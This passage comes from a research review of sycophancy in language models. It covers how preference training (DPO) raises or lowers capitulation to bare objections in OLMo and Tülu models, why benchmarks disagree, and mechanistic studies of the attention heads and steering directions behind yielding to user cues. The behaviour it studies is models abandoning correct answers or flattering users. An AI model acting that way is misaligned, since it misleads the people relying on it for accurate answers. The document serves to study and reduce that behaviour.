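In the Qwen pairs, capitulation rose when the more accurate teacher's answers were preferred and fell when they were rejected, the opposite of what the log-ratio predicts. The OLMo 2 pairs fit the log-ratio better, since preferring the weaker but more sycophantic teacher raised capitulation. The two Qwen teachers capitulate at nearly the same rate, so those pairs are a weak test of the effect of teacher sycophancy, but something else must have doubled the student's capitulation. The teachers' differences in accuracy and sycophancy probably both contribute.

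One way capability could increase sycophancy is by making models more obedient. Six of the 11 objections contain a command, such as "Try again" or "Correct yourself immediately", and stronger models tend to follow instructions better. A student that learns to prefer the more responsive answer might also obey a user who tells it to correct a mistake it hasn't made. Wei and colleagues suspected a similar confusion between opinions and instructions in PaLM.

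Training on this data can improve a model's capabilities without making it much more likely to capitulate, even if a gap in capability between the teachers helped to cause both effects. Fel and colleagues repeated OLMo 3's DPO training on the same data, but added a penalty that discouraged the model from using an internal signal of yielding to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. The 7-billion-parameter model kept DPO's gains on six benchmarks, while its capitulation stayed close to the SFT level. The penalty also worked on a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and on the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, where ordinary DPO had raised capitulation less.

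A signal too faint to detect in any single pair may still be measurable across the dataset. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used the activations that the preference pairs produced to predict, without any training, how DPO would change OLMo 3's values. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.74. This is compatible with the failure of the filters, because the prediction added up small effects over 260,000 pairs, while filtering meant finding a few pairs that contained the whole effect.

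### Why SycEval found almost no change

Yang and colleagues reported that the same OLMo 3 checkpoints rose only 3.3 points during DPO on SycEval, which they used to measure yielding on factual questions. The SFT model already had 95% of the DPO model's sycophancy on that test, compared with 40% on Blank and colleagues' main test.

Most of the conflict between the SycEval and MMLU results arises because every SycEval rebuttal names a wrong answer, while none of the 11 objections in the main MMLU test does. When Blank and colleagues tried six objections that did name a wrong option, such as "But isn't the answer B?", the rise in sycophancy disappeared. The table shows each rate in percent before and after DPO.

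| Test | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3, original data | Tülu 3, Qwen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, no option named | 12.5 → 31.6 | 11.4 → 7.0 | 11.4 → 27.0 |
| MMLU, wrong option named | 97.5 → 96.7 | 71.4 → 61.2 | 71.4 → 59.7 |
| SycEval, wrong answer named | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 | not tested |

OLMo 3's rate on the second test was already almost as high as it could go. Tülu 3's rate could have risen but fell, even with the Qwen answers that more than doubled how often it gave in to bare objections. Blank and colleagues say that naming an option does not affect their results because they compare models. This is wrong for the Tülu 3 runs, where naming an option reverses the direction of the change.

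The log-ratio account can explain part of this. When the user named a wrong option, Qwen3-0.6B gave in 59% of the time and Qwen3-32B 54%, so DPO had little difference between the teachers to exaggerate. The account explains the reversed-label result less well, because reversing the labels cut this kind of capitulation from 97.5% to 82%, while the teachers' rates would predict hardly any change.

The questions and scoring differ too. MMLU answers had to be a single letter, whereas SycEval used a language model to mark long written replies, in which a model can rework a sum or reason its way to the user's answer. SycEval also tested each checkpoint on the questions that checkpoint had answered correctly, so the questions changed from stage to stage, and its score mixes deference with capitulation. During DPO, OLMo 3's yielding rose from 46.9% to 53.5% on arithmetic but fell from 86.7% to 82.2%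 on medical questions, a difference hidden by SycEval's average.

The two studies agree about Tülu 3, whose original preference data lowered the rate of capitulation on both tests. The effect of preference training on capitulation therefore varies, even between two models from the same institute. Researchers could add a bare objection to SycEval and run it on the same checkpoints to see how much of the remaining disagreement over OLMo 3 comes from the questions and the scoring.

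## The attention heads and internal directions behind yielding

Comparing checkpoints shows when a model starts to yield more, but researchers have to examine its internals to learn whether training built a new mechanism or made more use of an old one.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates every token's activations. Much of each update comes from attention heads, which copy information from certain earlier tokens to the current one. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. At the end of a multiple-choice prompt, where the answer begins, one of them might copy the "B" from "I think the answer is B".

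Activation patching tests whether an attention head contributes to yielding. Researchers run the model on a question with and without the user's hint. They then repeat the run with the hint, but replace one head's output with its output from the run without the hint. If the model returns to the right answer, that head is on the path from the hint to the answer.

Steering uses an internal direction instead of an attention head. Researchers find the direction by taking the difference between a model's activations when it yielded and when it didn't, the same method they used to find the length direction in reward models. They then add the direction to the activations, or subtract it from them, while the model runs.

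### The same models in two formats

One team used these tools in two papers three months apart and reached nearly opposite conclusions about tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) compared five base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with their tuned versions. Each prompt contained one of seven cues pointing to a wrong option, such as a user's guess, an irrelevant fact or an invented earlier answer from the model. The team counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the cued option with it.

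Four of the five base models flipped less than 5% as often as their tuned versions. Llama 3.1's base model, for example, flipped 11 times and its tuned version about 5,950 times. Only Qwen2.5's base model flipped more than its tuned version. The team concluded that tuning largely shapes susceptibility to flipping.

But these are counts rather than rates, and a model can flip only on questions it first gets right. The base models had read the prompts in the tuned models' chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns. Gupta, Zhang and Jin reported in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (October 2026) that four of six base models answered only 11–16% of questions correctly in chat format, even without a cue, so they had few correct answers that could flip.

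The team therefore repeated the comparison in plain text, using only questions that both versions answered correctly. The table shows the percentage of those questions on which each model changed its answer.

| Model | Base, chat | Tuned, chat | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.0 | 62.2 | 69.9 | 62.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.0 | 37.3 | 70.5 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 47.5 | 75.1 | 58.4 |
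| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.9 | 14.5 | 50.8 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.5 | 14.8 | 24.8 | 7.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4 | 77.4 | 33.1 | 43.0 |

In plain text, every base model followed cues fairly often, and tuning clearly lowered the rate in four of the six. Tuning raised OLMo 2's rate, but the increase was not significant when the team scored the text the models wrote instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

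This undermines most of the July paper's behavioural evidence. It also weakens the paper's finding that OLMo 2's flip rate on questions it could answer correctly rose from 5.3% to 57.7% during SFT. Some of that increase may only reflect the model learning to use the chat format.

Testing in plain text also has a drawback, because people normally use tuned models in chat format. In chat format, OLMo 2's tuned version flipped 77% of the time, far more than its base model did in plain text. The two rates come from different sets of questions, and the chat set had only 31, but tuning may well have made this model flip more often in the format people use.

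The choice of measure matters as much as the format. On 383 prompts chosen without regard to any model's answers, Llama 3.1's base model, given plain text, flipped on 77% of the questions it answered correctly without the cue. Tülu 3's SFT model, built on the same base and given chat format, flipped on 63%. But the cue raised the probability of the wrong option by 31 percentage points in the base model and by 47 in the SFT model. The base model flipped more often even though the cue shifted its probabilities less, presumably because of the smaller leads that Yao and colleagues had found in base models.

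### Eight heads and four kinds of cue

The October paper also looked for the heads responsible. The team patched heads one at a time, ranked them by how many flips each reversed, and then patched the top eight together on mostly new flips. Patching these eight reversed 92% of flips in Llama 3.1 8B, 85% in Qwen2.5 7B and 69% in Gemma 2 9B, while patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In the larger Qwen2.5 14B, the effect was spread across more heads, and patching the top eight reversed only 44%.

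The flips came from four kinds of cue: a user's guess, an invented earlier answer, an irrelevant fact and a wrongly labelled example. When the team left one kind out of the ranking, the chosen heads still reversed 60–98% of the flips that kind caused in the two models tested.

The July paper had found a separate direction for each kind of cue. In Llama, the directions for a user's guess and an invented earlier answer pointed slightly opposite ways. The two findings are compatible, since one head can pass on different information in different prompts. The directions also had overlapping effects. Subtracting another cue's direction corrected 22% of Llama's flips, compared with 29% for the cue's own direction and 1% for a random one.

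To test whether tuning had built cue-following into the heads involved, the team replaced the weights of six heads in Tülu 3's SFT model with the base model's. These weights control where a head attends and what it writes. Three of the six heads attend mainly to the letter of the cued option, and the other three attend mainly elsewhere but reverse many flips when patched. Not all six were among the top eight. After the replacement, the SFT model chose the cued option on 81–82% of test prompts, compared with 80% before. Moving the SFT model's first 12 layers into the base model raised the base model's rate from 21% to 90%, so copying weights can change behaviour in this set-up. The relevant change therefore does not seem to lie in the six heads' weights, though tuning could have changed the input they receive from other layers.

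The high reversal rates are also partly expected, because patching copies in a head's output from a run where the model answered correctly. A head that carries the model's answer, whatever led to it, will therefore tend to restore the correct answer. Distinguishing such heads from those that respond to the user requires a case where the answer changes but nobody has stated an opinion.

### Where the opinion takes over

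*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) created that case by swapping the letters of two options. If the right answer moves from D to B, the model's choice of letter should change without any pressure from the user.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the important heads from layer 17 onwards, which retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give, affected both kinds of change. A group of earlier heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion, and the opinion began to influence the answer position around layer 12. On questions chosen because the model had yielded on all of them, patching four of these earlier heads cut the rate of yielding from 100% to 13.5%.

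The strongest Llama head in the October paper is in layer 17, so some of the paper's eight heads probably help to select answers in general. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes heads of this sort, which copy whichever option they attend to, and persuasive text changes which option that is. The main head it identifies in OLMo 2 is also the one the October paper found to be strongest, which is reassuring because the two teams are separate.

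An opinion thus reaches the answer position before the model has retrieved an answer. This helps interpret an earlier result. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated which option Llama would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. Without an opinion, a preference for the right option developed in the middle-to-late layers. With a wrong opinion, the user's option became the more likely choice around layer 19.

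In Wang and colleagues' measurements, the right option never gained a strong lead once the user had stated an opinion. The opinion therefore seems to redirect retrieval before the model has settled on an answer, which differs slightly from the override of learned knowledge they describe. Their patching experiment can't locate the process because it replaced activations at Llama's last layer, which is close to replacing the answer itself.

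They also found that "I believe" produced 13.6% more agreement on average than "they believe", while the user's claimed level of expertise changed agreement by at most 4.4% in any model. Yao and colleagues found that the source mattered more, but they compared a professor with a stranger who was nearly always wrong, which is a much sharper contrast than the one between an expert and a beginner.

### Bare objections and free answers

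Whether the user names an answer or merely objects changed the results of many behavioural tests, and it also affects which attention heads are most influential. Chen and colleagues let Llama answer, then had the user reject the answer and propose another. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the opinion was in the original prompt. When the user only said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", four of the ten were the same. Several of the others encoded the original right answer, which suggests they help suppress it.

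Yielding to a named answer in conversation therefore resembles deference internally, while yielding to a bare objection relies partly on other heads. Nobody has traced these heads in OLMo 3, but if the model works similarly, that would help explain how DPO could raise one kind of yielding and leave the other almost unchanged.

Patching the heads from the October paper had much less effect outside multiple choice. On open trivia questions where the user stated a wrong belief, it reversed 15.6% of flips in Gemma 2 2B and 7.1% (4 of 56) in Llama. Patching random sets of heads reversed 7.1% and 5.4%, respectively. In conversations where the user challenged a right answer, patching a similar set reversed 75% of Gemma's retractions but only 44% of Llama's.

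Chen and colleagues found that more carried over to trivia, where eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same as in multiple choice. Perhaps the heads that carry an opinion work in both settings, while the later ones mainly select answer letters. But a match in ranking doesn't show how many trivia answers those heads control, so the evidence for a single mechanism behind everyday sycophancy is still weak.

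### Two hundred ordinary examples

If base models already follow cues in plain text, a little training in the chat format might be enough to make them follow cues in chat too. To test this, Gupta and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1's base model on about 200 generic examples from Tülu 3's SFT data, none containing a cue. In chat format, the model then chose the cued option on 86–94% of test prompts, depending on the sample of examples. Tülu 3's SFT model, trained on 939,000 examples, chose it on 80%. Intervening on the eight heads found in Meta's tuned Llama undid 54–73% of the new flips. Even tuning on 200 coding examples raised the rate to 81–91%.

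The comparison with the SFT model is a little unfair because the percentages include questions whose answers the models did not know. Without a cue, the models trained on 200 examples answered only 48–54% correctly, compared with 73% for the SFT model. But the rise from the base model's 21% is too large for this to matter much.

An experiment without any training gave a similar result. When eight ordinary exchanges formatted as chat turns came before the question, the base model flipped on 19 of 41 prompts, which came from only 11 different questions. With the same text but no chat roles, it flipped on none. Another control was meant to test whether the chat markers alone were enough, but the model almost never gave either the right or the suggested answer.

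These runs used no preference labels and no reward model. Some of the SFT examples were written by models and could have carried traces of their sycophancy, as OLMo 3's apparently neutral preference data did. But Blank and colleagues needed tens of thousands of pairs for a large effect, so 200 examples seem far too few to explain the effect here. The model more probably learned to answer in chat format and then treated cues much as it already did in plain text.

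### What the last training stage changes

The final reinforcement learning stage had a smaller but very consistent effect. Gupta and colleagues measured susceptibility, meaning how much a cue raises the probability of the option it names, before and after this stage in two sizes of Tülu 3 and three of OLMo 2. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 tests, by 1 to 12 percentage points, and 11 of the increases remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The exception was Tülu 3 70B, whose weights changed 45 times less during this stage than those of the 8B model.

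This stage used verifiable rewards, so its reward did not reflect annotators' preference for agreement. But the overall training recipe can matter more than this last step. Meta's tuned model, built on the same base as Tülu 3 8B, was about 15 points less susceptible than Tülu 3's final version.

To find out what had changed, the team took the attention patterns that one checkpoint produced in six middle layers and imposed them on the other checkpoint. Everything else in the receiving model stayed the same. The share of the difference that moved with the patterns is

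$$M=\frac{S_{\text{swapped}}-S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{donor}}-S_{\text{own}}}$$

where $S$ is average susceptibility, "own" is the receiving checkpoint before the swap, and "donor" is the checkpoint that supplies the patterns. If susceptibility is 40 points before the swap, 45 after it and 48 in the donor, $M$ is about 0.63. For users' guesses, the measured values ran from 0.61 to 0.73 in Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, whichever checkpoint received the patterns. Much of the increase therefore came from a change in which tokens the model attends to, at least on the 57 and 54 prompts tested.

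The team set pass marks for many of its experiments in advance and lists thirteen that it missed. One required the six middle layers to move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set outside the circuit's middle and reader layers. This failed in Tülu 3, where random sets that happened to include layer 17 moved 63–74%. The team then drew 20 new random sets without layer 17 for each model, and none moved as much as 30%. Because it chose this exclusion after seeing the first results and reused the same questions, the second test is weaker evidence that the middle layers are special.

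Another failed prediction is a bigger problem for the idea of a compact circuit. When the team changed only how strongly the heads that read the cued letter attended to the cue, this shifted about 36% of the difference in OLMo 2 and none of it in Tülu 3. Reinforcement learning therefore did not simply change the attention of those few heads in Tülu 3.

Reducing attention to the cue makes models yield less to wrong cues, but it also blocks good advice. In Gemma 2 2B, cutting this attention to a tenth removed 75% of the wrong answers that wrong cues had added and 76% of the right answers that correct cues had added. Deleting the agreement direction from reward models had a similar drawback.

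### Having a representation and using it

An internal direction for sycophancy forms very early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found it in OLMo 3 by describing a fictional character, Alex, as either sycophantic or the opposite and having each checkpoint continue the text. A judge model selected the coherent continuations that showed the intended trait. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the sycophantic continuations and those for the opposite ones.

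Adding a direction extracted within the first 0.22% of pretraining still made the finished assistant more sycophantic. But the direction had shifted a good deal by the end of pretraining. The cosine between its earliest and final versions was about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Results were much the same in Apertus 8B, whose earliest available checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

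A model needs some representation of flattery to continue a story about a flatterer, but it may not use that representation when a user questions its answer. The same method also found an "evil" direction early in pretraining, yet OLMo 3's assistant does not ordinarily act like a villain. To show that the model uses the flattery direction when it yields, researchers would have to remove that direction and see whether the model yields less often.

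A model can become harder to steer towards sycophancy and still back down more often without steering, as OLMo 3 did after DPO. *Tracing Persona Vectors* found that steering towards sycophancy became less effective mainly at the DPO stage. Blank and colleagues found that DPO more than doubled how often the same 7-billion-parameter model gave up right answers after a bare objection.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found attention heads in 12 models that signal that a statement is false while the model is agreeing with it. Silencing these heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but left factual accuracy almost unchanged, so the signal normally reduces sycophantic agreement. Meta's further tuning between Llama 3.1 and 3.3 cut sycophancy to about a tenth of its earlier level, but the heads remained.

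The July paper had searched for such representations in base models by testing whether their activations could distinguish prompts on which the tuned model changed its answer from prompts on which it didn't. After controlling for the questions, the paper found only a weak signal for everything except a user's guess. These prompts were also in chat format, so the signal may have been weak partly because the base models could barely answer the questions.

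### Agreement and praise

A model that agrees too readily may not also praise too much. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* looked for separate directions for agreement with a false claim, agreement with a true claim, and praise. Its main data were sums and simple facts that the model knew. The user's claim was either true or false, and a sentence of praise was either present or absent.

In Qwen3-30B's early layers, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly unrelated to both throughout. Adding the false-agreement direction changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed the rates of true agreement and praise by about 1 point at most. The behaviours separated less cleanly in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed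 its rate by 38.8 points but also changed the rate of one kind of agreement by 7.9.

A single agreement signal, combined with a separate signal for truth, could produce the two directions found for true and false agreement, because the cases differ in whether the answer is correct. The model may therefore not have two mechanisms for agreeing. Either way, the assistant's activations contain information that distinguishes justified from unjustified agreement, at least on easy questions. The reward models in *One Bias After Another* separated the two much less well, but on harder material.

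The evidence on praise is narrower. The researchers wrote the praise in stock sentences such as "You are fantastic" and had no natural set of flattering replies to test on. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's contribution. Nobody has shown that a direction learned from compliments attached to arithmetic problems also controls a glowing review of a weak essay.
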